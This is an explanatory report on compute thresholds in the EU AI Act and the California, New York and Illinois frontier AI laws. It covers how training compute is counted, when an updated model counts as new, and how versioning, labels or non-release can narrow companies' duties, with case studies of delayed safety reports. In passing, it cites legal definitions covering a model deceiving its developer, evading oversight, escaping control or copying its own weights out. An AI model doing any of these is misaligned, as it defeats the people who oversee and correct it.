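# Compute thresholds in AI regulation, and how version numbers, labels and split training can avoid them

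## What a compute threshold is and which laws use one

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law presumes or declares that an AI model falls under its rules. It counts the computation the developer used to train the model, not the computation users later need to run it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a compute threshold. Developers of models above the threshold have duties such as assessing catastrophic risks and reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

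A developer whose model stays under the threshold avoids most or all of those duties. Some models stay under it because they are small or efficient. Others might stay under it because the developer trains them in stages, releases them as a series of small version updates, or trains them on the outputs of a larger model. Whether any of these methods works depends on each law's wording, which is hard to understand without knowing what the threshold measures.

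### What the number counts

An AI model of the kind these laws cover consists mostly of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer sets these parameters by repeatedly running data from a large dataset through the model, measuring the error in its predictions, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. This process is arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding numbers with a movable decimal point. Engineers call these steps floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations over the whole training process.

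Training compute is a total number of operations (FLOP), which is easily confused with speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds*, a defence of such rules by Heim and Koessler (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. A slow car can cover the same distance as a fast one by driving for longer, and a developer with few chips can likewise reach any threshold eventually.

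For language models, a standard rule of thumb gives the total without any knowledge of the hardware:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, a token being a word or a piece of one. The six has a simple origin. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, which adds four. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. For those, N is the number in use.)

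Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released for free download in 2024, shows the rule at work. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California's threshold is 10^26, ten times higher. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the EU threshold but less than two-fifths of California's. A model of this size would cross the EU threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and California's after about 41 trillion. Training Llama 3.1 405B took as much compute as about 200,000 A100 chips could deliver in a week at full speed, which real training runs never sustain.

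The formula is approximate because it leaves out some of the arithmetic inside the model. It covers one training run, excluding earlier experiments and later fine-tuning. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the share of their capacity used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the EU's executive interprets its own law, allow both a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach. A company that has to notify the Commission must report its estimate to two significant digits and describe how it calculated it.

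When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard way to measure compute. They did not think this mattered much, because the compute used in the largest pre-training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a moderate error would equal a few months of growth. That is reasonable for the field as a whole, but if a company plans a run to finish just under the threshold, the choice of method could decide whether the law applies.

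### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for using compute as a threshold starts with scaling laws, the repeated finding that a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers increase training compute, along with parameters and data. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models can be harmful in more ways, either because people misuse them or because people rely on them more heavily.

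Each link in that chain is weaker than the one before. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* distinguishes performance (the error rate) from capabilities (the tasks a model can complete). Compute predicts performance well but capabilities unevenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring rather than to the models. The article argues that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since a sum is either correct or it isn't. Either way, a compute figure gives legislators a rough idea of how capable a model will be in general, but a poor idea of which particular things it will be able to do.

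Developers can estimate compute before training starts, which matters as much as the measure's accuracy. They have to budget their chips in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will use, whereas capability tests need a model that is at least partly trained. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider (the company legally responsible for a model) should estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, even though the model does not yet exist. If the estimate is lower, the provider should keep monitoring its use of compute through training and for the rest of the model's life. The laws in California, New York and Illinois have a similar effect because their definitions cover a person who has only started to train a model of the required size.

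The other main advantage of a high compute threshold is that it leaves out universities, individual researchers and most start-ups without a written exemption, because reaching 10^25 or 10^26 operations takes specialised chips and a great deal of money. The European Commission also notes that compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training examples, so one number can replace separate limits on model size and data. Outsiders can check compute too, since a cloud company knows how much computing it sold even if it knows nothing about the model.

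California's legislature wrote much of this reasoning into its statute. The law, reproduced in the AI legislation database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether the definitions need updating. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated that judgment is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three criteria, unlike most measures of danger.

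Heim and Koessler also think compute is hard to game. For a given architecture and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model, which poses less risk. A developer that stays below the threshold this way has done roughly what the regulator wanted. Heim and Koessler class improvements in algorithms as gradual progress, not evasion.

This argument holds for developers that really do use less compute, but not for a developer that uses the full amount and arranges for part of it not to be counted. It is also weaker where a technique that needs little compute greatly improves a model. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. In the models they knew of in 2024, fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training.

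### A first filter, not a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for a model's capability and a cruder one for its risk of large-scale harm. A threshold will therefore catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, so they want it used mainly to pick out models that deserve a closer look. In their view, a company whose model crosses the threshold should have to tell the regulator what it is building and put real effort into finding out what the model can do. The results, such as those of tests against capability thresholds, should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would let a law require precautions based on compute alone, provided that the company can have them lifted if they turn out to be unnecessary.

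The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful stand-in for risk and that any fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misdescribes what the existing rules use the number for, which is a reasonable answer to her first point. Her second is harder to dismiss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which broadly favours thresholds, cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could reach the same performance with one-sixteenth of the compute. Matching a model that once needed 10^26 operations would then take about 6 × 10^24, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

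The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a threshold can be too narrow, or so broad that it burdens fairly benign models. Some error in both directions is tolerable if the threshold is only a first filter and someone reviews what it lets through. Without that review, the threshold is the whole test, and a developer whose model falls below it faces no further scrutiny under the law.

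### The laws that use one

The United States was the first government to adopt a compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set it at 10^26 operations. Companies developing models above that threshold had to notify the federal government of current or planned training, report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. A separate reporting rule applied to owners of large computing clusters, whether or not they had trained anything, and was based on the clusters' speed in operations per second. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

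California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill also used a compute threshold to define which models it covered. The legislature passed it, and the governor vetoed it. Neither the order nor the bill has legal force now, but all three state laws that followed keep the figure of 10^26 operations.

The EU uses two compute thresholds in applying its AI Act. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, is set in the Commission's guidelines rather than in the Act itself. It helps to identify a "general-purpose AI model", one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model normally qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The Commission describes this amount of compute as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data, which is about 17 trillion tokens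 by the formula above. The threshold is only indicative. The category excludes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, and it includes an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

The Act itself sets the upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so classes it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, using evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Arguing that safeguards make the model safe won't help, because the Commission considers that the model still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

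The Commission will base its enforcement of the Act on the interpretation in the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses its compute threshold as a definition rather than a presumption. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (broadly, one trained on wide-ranging data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model in California, however capable it is, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold has no procedure for contesting the classification. The EU's classification ultimately depends on capability, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as one with systemic risk. A developer that stays under the threshold therefore avoids the state laws entirely but has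 only a favourable starting position in Europe.

A smaller difference is that the states count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. Nearly all training uses floating-point operations today, but Heim and Koessler note that this could change. Under the states' wording, a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching to integer (whole-number) arithmetic.

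New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word. New York's governor signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, having negotiated changes to it, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed his state's law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 (DLA Piper, 2026), so as of December 2026 only California's is in force.

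| Law | Threshold | Start date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose AI model | Over 10^23 FLOP, plus ability to generate language, or images or video from text (indicative) | 2 August 2025 | Technical documentation; copyright policy; public summary of training content |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP (presumption, open to challenge) | 2 August 2025 | The duties above, plus notification, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
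| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 | All frontier developers: transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days. Above $500 million: published safety framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | 1 January 2027 | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Above $500 million: also an ownership disclosure statement, renewed every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
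| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | As New York, but the disclosure statement is renewed yearly. Above $500 million: also a yearly independent audit |

The revenue figure covers the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year, and it greatly affects a company's duties once it crosses the compute threshold. A smaller developer above 10^26 operations must publish a fairly limited transparency report that gives a website, a means of contact, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger.

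A "large frontier developer" must also write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk. The statutes define this as a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments with each new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

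The penalty clauses in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply only to large frontier developers, which face up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California caps its penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. These sums are small for companies that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. Their stronger motive for staying under the threshold is probably to avoid the work of compliance and the publicity that comes with it.

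Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists transparency reports alongside the duties that begin in 2028, but the Illinois Act sets that year only for the framework and the audit. The basic transparency report therefore appears to be due from January 2027. For a year, large developers would have to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, although California already does.

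All three state laws largely follow the advice to use compute as a filter. A developer that crosses the threshold must disclose and report, and a large developer must also follow its own published framework, but the states do not prescribe particular safeguards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The EU goes further than the states by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks as well as assess them. In the United States, regulation comes largely from the states. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), though for some duties all three states will accept compliance with equivalent federal standards if these are adopted.

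### Where avoidance becomes possible

Llama 3.1 405B was an easy case because it had one long training run. Suppose instead that a company with more than $500 million in revenue spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training a model and releases it as version 1. It then spends another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks, and sells the result as version 2. If both stages count towards one model, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and version 2 is a frontier model in all three states. But if version 2 is a new model whose count starts at zero, both models are well under the threshold and the company has no obligations under those states' frontier-model laws.

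The drafters anticipated this arrangement. The state laws add the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run, and the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. The rules are harder to apply when a second company does the later training, or when the first company uses its large model to generate training data for a small one. The threshold is the same in all of these cases, so whether a model crosses it depends on what counts as one model and what compute the law adds to that model's total.

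## When a changed model counts as a new model

Developers usually keep training a model after they release it, and sell the results under names such as 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The compute definitions in the EU's AI Act and the three state laws are based on the number of operations, with no mention of names or version numbers, so a developer can't bring a model under a threshold by calling it a minor update.

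Names could still matter elsewhere in these laws, because some duties arise whenever a developer releases a "new" model or a "modified" version of an old one. Someone then has to decide whether the product on sale today is the same model as the one on sale last month. The EU and California answer that question differently when the original developer makes the changes. (When another company makes them, the EU applies a separate test, based on a third of the original model's training compute.)

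### One pre-training run, one model

The AI Act does not define where one model ends and the next begins, so the European Commission did so in its guidelines of July 2025. The Commission noted that developers now build models in ways that blur this boundary, such as merging the parameters of several models or storing parameters at lower precision so that the model costs less to run. It therefore deliberately defined a model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the "large pre-training run", the main run on a large amount of data that builds its general capabilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle and does not create a new model.

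Under this rule, a provider that pre-trains a model once and then spends two years on reinforcement learning still has one model, however many products it sells. This holds even if a contractor does the later training, because work done on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. Other cases are less clear, such as a customer fine-tuning a model through the provider's online service. The Commission will judge these case by case, and one important factor is who controls the model's weights.

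The Commission first proposed a different approach. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), a working draft on which the AI Office that supervises these rules sought comments in April 2025, separated "distinct models" from "model versions". A second large pre-training run would always have produced a distinct model, but a provider's own changes to an existing model could also have done so. For models with systemic risk, changes would have done so if they used more than a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The AI Office would have presumed that such changes significantly altered the systemic risk, and the provider would have had to document and assess the resulting model separately.

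The fraction was a third of the legal threshold, not of the model's own training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, that third, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, is only 1.5 percent of the training compute. A developer at that scale could have created a legally new model with a modest round of fine-tuning, and might have done so several times a year.

The AI Office said at the time that this part was especially likely to change, and the Commission dropped it. The law firm Orrick compares the two texts in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) and describes later work by the original provider as "never a new model" under the final version. Another firm, Clifford Chance, reads the final text more cautiously in *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), writing that the large pre-training run "appears to be" the central concept.

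The final rule is harder to game than the draft. Under the draft, a provider could have tried to avoid a separate assessment by keeping each round of training below a set amount of compute. The final rule sets no such amount. But it also doesn't automatically require a new assessment when a provider spends an enormous amount of compute on an existing model, so the rules on updates have to cover that case.

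### What a new name changes in Europe

A provider can't avoid its duties by renaming a model. The provider must keep the technical documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle and apply its copyright policy to later training as well. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must continuously assess and reduce that risk.

The compute total also carries over. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and later adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, and the provider must notify the Commission even if it sells the result under an unrelated brand. A provider may also have persuaded the Commission that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced. If the facts behind that decision change substantially, as they might after long further training, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the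 Commission can reverse its decision.

A drawback of the same rule is that duties tied to a model's first release do not start again for a much stronger successor built on the same pre-training run. Under the Act, a provider places a model "on the market" when it first makes it available in the EU, and the successor legally counts as the old model, which is already on the market. A company could double its model's score on a test of hacking ability through reinforcement learning alone, and the result would still not be a new model in the Commission's terms.

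Whether a changed model counts as new matters most for older models. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the guidelines apply this deadline to those models "throughout their entire lifecycle". That seems to mean that a provider with a base model from early 2025 could keep releasing improved versions of it without complying until August 2027, while a rival that finished a new base model in September 2025 had to comply from the day of release. Clifford Chance thinks the rules should, however, apply to a third party that significantly changes one of these older models after August 2025, though the firm expects disputes about how this works in practice.

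How much a provider can gain this way depends on how long an old base model stays competitive. It could stay competitive for years if reinforcement learning supplies most of the improvement between releases. The advantage is also temporary, since by December 2026 the transitional period has only eight months left.

A developer can train an existing model further on trillions of tokens of broad data, which is much like pre-training except that it starts from old weights. The Commission's guidelines describe the large pre-training run by its purpose and give no amount of data or compute at which such a continuation becomes a second large run, so a provider has some room to choose the description that suits it. The choice would not reset the compute total, because the Commission also counts the training behind any reused weights. It could, however, determine whether the model keeps its transitional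 period and whether the provider has to prepare full documentation for a new model or only update the existing documents.

### Updates under the Code of Practice

Since a stronger successor may not count as a new model, the EU relies on providers to reassess models that change. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, contains the detailed rules. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance some other way. The Commission has said that these other companies may receive more requests for information, including about changes they make to their models after release.

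A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it first places a model with systemic risk on the market. It must identify the risks, analyse each one with methods such as model evaluations, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards and reassess if they are not. The signatory gives the results to the AI Office in a Model Report by the time of release. The report also describes in general terms how the signatory plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ, so the AI Office should have some warning of a large upgrade.

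After release, a signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for considering the risks acceptable. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities through further post-training, access to additional tools, or an increase in inference compute (the computation a model uses while answering). Only further post-training adds training compute, so the Code covers upgrades that do not count toward a compute threshold, such as giving an unchanged model control of a web browser.

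A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model. It doesn't have to repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. In other cases, such as a serious incident involving a similar model, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them. The signatory must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of its confirmation. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report immediately.

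According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies must complete the full process before releasing a new model or "ahead of a significant update of an existing one". So a signatory does much the same safety work for a large upgrade whether or not the result legally counts as a new model.

A company could get round this by releasing ten small upgrades, each too minor to count as a material change, that together produce a very different model. The Code deals with this fairly well. For its most capable models, a signatory must reassess the risks and update the report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. Small changes add up because the comparison is with the last report, not the last release. A signatory can also skip the update if it will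 release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer compared with one whose risks have already been assessed.

The signatory itself first decides whether a change is material, and this is the weak point. The AI Office can question that decision, demand information, run its own evaluations and order a model's recall. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers help only if the AI Office notices a change that the signatory thought too small to report.

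### "Substantially modified" in California

California Senate Bill 53 (2025), which has no lifecycle rule, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an older one. Large frontier developers (those with revenue above $500 million) must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators in the report. Many developers already publish a system card with each major release, and the card is enough if it contains the required information.

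The law does not define "new" either, but this matters little because California requires the same transparency report for a new model and a substantially modified one. A developer does gain a good deal by arguing that a release is only a minor modification, which requires no new report.

The statute leaves "substantially" undefined. Instead, each large frontier developer must explain in its published safety framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The company therefore decides initially, using a test it wrote. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this as the law's general approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies ways to check their claims.

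A test the developer writes itself still has some legal force. The developer must follow its published framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it has done so. It can change the test, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, a company that promised a report after any notable rise in dangerous capabilities could not quietly skip one.

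The statute sets no minimum standard for this test, though. A developer could write a vague test, or one based on its own version numbers that requires a report for each whole-number version but none for decimal versions.

It is uncertain whether a court would accept a test that a developer sets in its own framework. The best argument against doing so is that smaller frontier developers also owe a transparency report for a "substantially modified" version, but don't have to write a framework. For them, the phrase needs a meaning that doesn't depend on any company's own test, and it would be odd if the same words meant something looser for larger companies. On that reading, a developer could follow its framework and still be wrong about whether a version is substantially modified.

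California's SB 53 also doesn't specify which earlier model a changed model should be compared with. It refers only to "an existing frontier model", whereas the Code of Practice measures change against the last report. A developer could compare each release with the one immediately before it and conclude every time that little had changed. Comparing it with the last model for which the developer published a report would also be possible, and would fit the purpose of the law better. The state's annual review of definitions may not settle this, because it covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but not "substantially modified".

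### The same words in New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act required no transparency report. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended Act adds one modelled on California's. In almost the same words as California's law, it requires a developer to publish the report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. According to Morrison Foerster, New York also requires a large developer's framework to cover how the company decides that a model has changed enough to require disclosure.

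New York is more likely to get a firm definition of "substantially modified." The Act gives an office within the state's Department of Financial Services the job of implementing the law, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reports that this office can adopt rules and regulations as needed. The office could use that power to define the term. Companies that sell the same model across the country would then have a reason to follow New York's definition everywhere.

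The Illinois General Assembly used the same formula, and its act does not define "substantial" either, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out. The Illinois framework duty does not start until 2028, so a large developer will apparently have to decide during 2027 which changes are substantial without an Illinois framework to guide it. It will probably use the framework it wrote for California.

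Illinois adds an outside check from 2028, when independent auditors will assess whether developers comply with the Act, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. An auditor could compare a company's list of releases with its list of transparency reports and ask why some releases have none. This would make it harder for a company to ignore its own test for what counts as a new model, though it would not fix a weak test.

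### What an unreleased model escapes

The rules on new and modified models mostly take effect when a developer releases a model. Other duties start earlier, so a developer that does not release a powerful model avoids only some of the law's requirements.

| What the developer does | EU (including the Code of Practice) | California |
|---|---|---|
| Plans or starts a large training run | Notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP; a signatory confirms its safety framework within four weeks of notifying | Becomes a frontier developer; if large, must have a published framework |
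| Uses an unreleased model internally | Has the duties that come with release, if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU | If large, sends the state confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Releases a model for the first time | Completes documentation, a summary of training content, a full risk assessment and a Model Report | Publishes a transparency report |
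| Releases a changed version | Updates the documents; reassesses first if the change is material | Publishes a transparency report if the change is substantial |
| Discovers a serious incident | Sends a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

California law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A developer does not deploy a model by letting its own staff use it, or by giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore use a model internally for a year, and let outside testers examine it, without publishing a transparency report.

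During that year, a large developer must still have a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. It must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, though it can propose a different schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may not learn that the model exists. A smaller frontier developer has neither duty. For its unreleased models, California requires little more than incident reports and truthful statements about catastrophic risk.

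The incident-reporting rule is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which for property damage starts at $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An unreleased model that broke into another company's computers and did a few million dollars of damage might not meet any of these conditions. The EU's rule is broader. The Commission expects reports of serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is hurt, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems.

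The EU also relies more on release in that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission expects early notification from companies that train a model to sell, but not from those that intend to keep it for research. To limit this gap, the Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that screens a company's European job applicants would probably count as placed on the market, but one that only helps researchers design the next model probably would not, although the provider's product may depend on that work. The guidelines give no example close enough to settle the question.

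### Three releases under two sets of rules

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue has signed the Code of Practice. In 2026 it releases a model called 5, which took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. Months later it adds 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to the same base and releases the result as 5.1. It then pre-trains a new base, using 2 × 10^26 operations in all, and calls this model 5.2.

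| Release | Compute that counts | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 | New model: notification, documentation, full risk assessment, Model Report | New frontier model: transparency report with risk summaries |
| 5.1 | 2.1 × 10^26 | Same model as 5: updated documents, and a new assessment before release if the change is material | Transparency report if the company's test, or a court, treats the change as substantial |
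| 5.2 | 2.0 × 10^26 | New model: everything required for 5, again | New frontier model: transparency report with risk summaries |

Model 5.1 is the difficult case. Its extra training used about 20 times the compute that would have made it a distinct model under the Commission's April 2025 draft, but under the final guidelines it is still model 5. Because the company has signed the Code, it must still complete a new assessment before release if the training made the model materially more capable. In California, the company applies the test in its own framework. The extra training used 40 percent as much compute as all earlier training, which would be hard to call insubstantial, but the statute sets no percentage. If the company's test depends on measured capabilities and the scores barely moved, it could defend publishing nothing.

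Legally, 5.2 is as new a model as 5 was, although its name makes it look like as small a step as 5.1. If the company had called the reinforcement-learning version "6" instead of "5.1", its duties in the EU would be the same. The California statute would also apply in the same way, though a company that advertised a new generation would find it awkward to argue that it had made no substantial change.

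Because 5.2 has a new base, its compute total starts from zero. Suppose better data and algorithms had let the company train it with 8 × 10^25 operations instead of 2 × 10^26. In the EU, it would still be far above the threshold of 10^25 and would need the full set of documents. In California, it would not be a frontier model even if it outperformed 5.1 on every test, so the company could release it without a transparency report.

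## What release names and labels have avoided in practice

A name alone changes little under the EU's and California's rules, but companies have pointed to names and labels when they released models without the usual safety information. They have called a model "experimental" or "not a frontier model", or described it as a small update to an earlier one. The clearest cases date from 2025, before California's law took effect, so those companies could at most have broken a promise.

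In July 2023, several leading AI companies promised the White House to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Google also committed to a G7 code of conduct that October. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google, OpenAI and others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include public reporting on what models can do and how companies assess their risks. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes all three promises, none of which a regulator can enforce.

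The table lists the releases where a name or label affected what the public learned. The last column assumes that each model met the law's threshold, which outsiders often can't confirm.

| Release | Name or label | Public safety document | Laws then in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | "Experimental" | Short card after 22 days, detailed results after 34 | None |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | "Not a frontier model" | No system card; some test scores a month later | None |
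| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Unchanged name | None at release; an explanation after OpenAI withdrew the update | None |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Incremental version | 22-page addendum at release | EU, probably with a transitional period |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | "Preview" | Short card in the month of release | EU and California |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Separate name | Card for GPT-5.4 Thinking only | EU and California |
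| Grok 4.20, spring 2026 | "Beta" | Card dated after sales had begun | EU and California |

A missing public document is better evidence of a breach in California than in the EU. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send their Model Reports to the AI Office, and outsiders can't see whether a signatory has sent one.

### "Experimental": Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, saying that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no report because the release was "experimental". According to TIME, she said that Google uses such releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She also said that Google had already run its safety tests and would publish a model card at the production launch.

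Days before Doshi spoke, Google had offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, so the release was not very limited. Google did this because it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April, almost five weeks after the release, it replaced this with a 17-page version that described specific evaluations and reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Google had said it would publish a detailed technical report only once per model family, after general availability. Google's technical report appeared in late June.

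In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The campaign group PauseAI published the letter, and in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* it argued that governments' AI safety summits would lose their legitimacy if companies could ignore what they had signed there. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the outside testers. Google had given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it.

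In April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion the company had reneged on its promises was "inaccurate", and in August Google said it was fulfilling its commitments, including those made in Seoul. The Seoul text, as reported, sets no deadline, so Google can argue that it complied with the wording. It is harder for Google to argue that it kept its White House promise, because Google itself said the model beat its competitors.

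The cost of testing can't explain the delay, since Google had already done the tests. A more plausible innocent explanation is that the model was still changing and Google did not want to document a version it would soon replace, although it published two versions of the card within two weeks while the model was still a preview. Google may also have used the label more to justify the delay afterwards than as a reason to delay in the first place. OpenAI was also late, by 22 days, in publishing the report on its Deep Research tool in February 2025, though it too said it had tested the tool rigorously.

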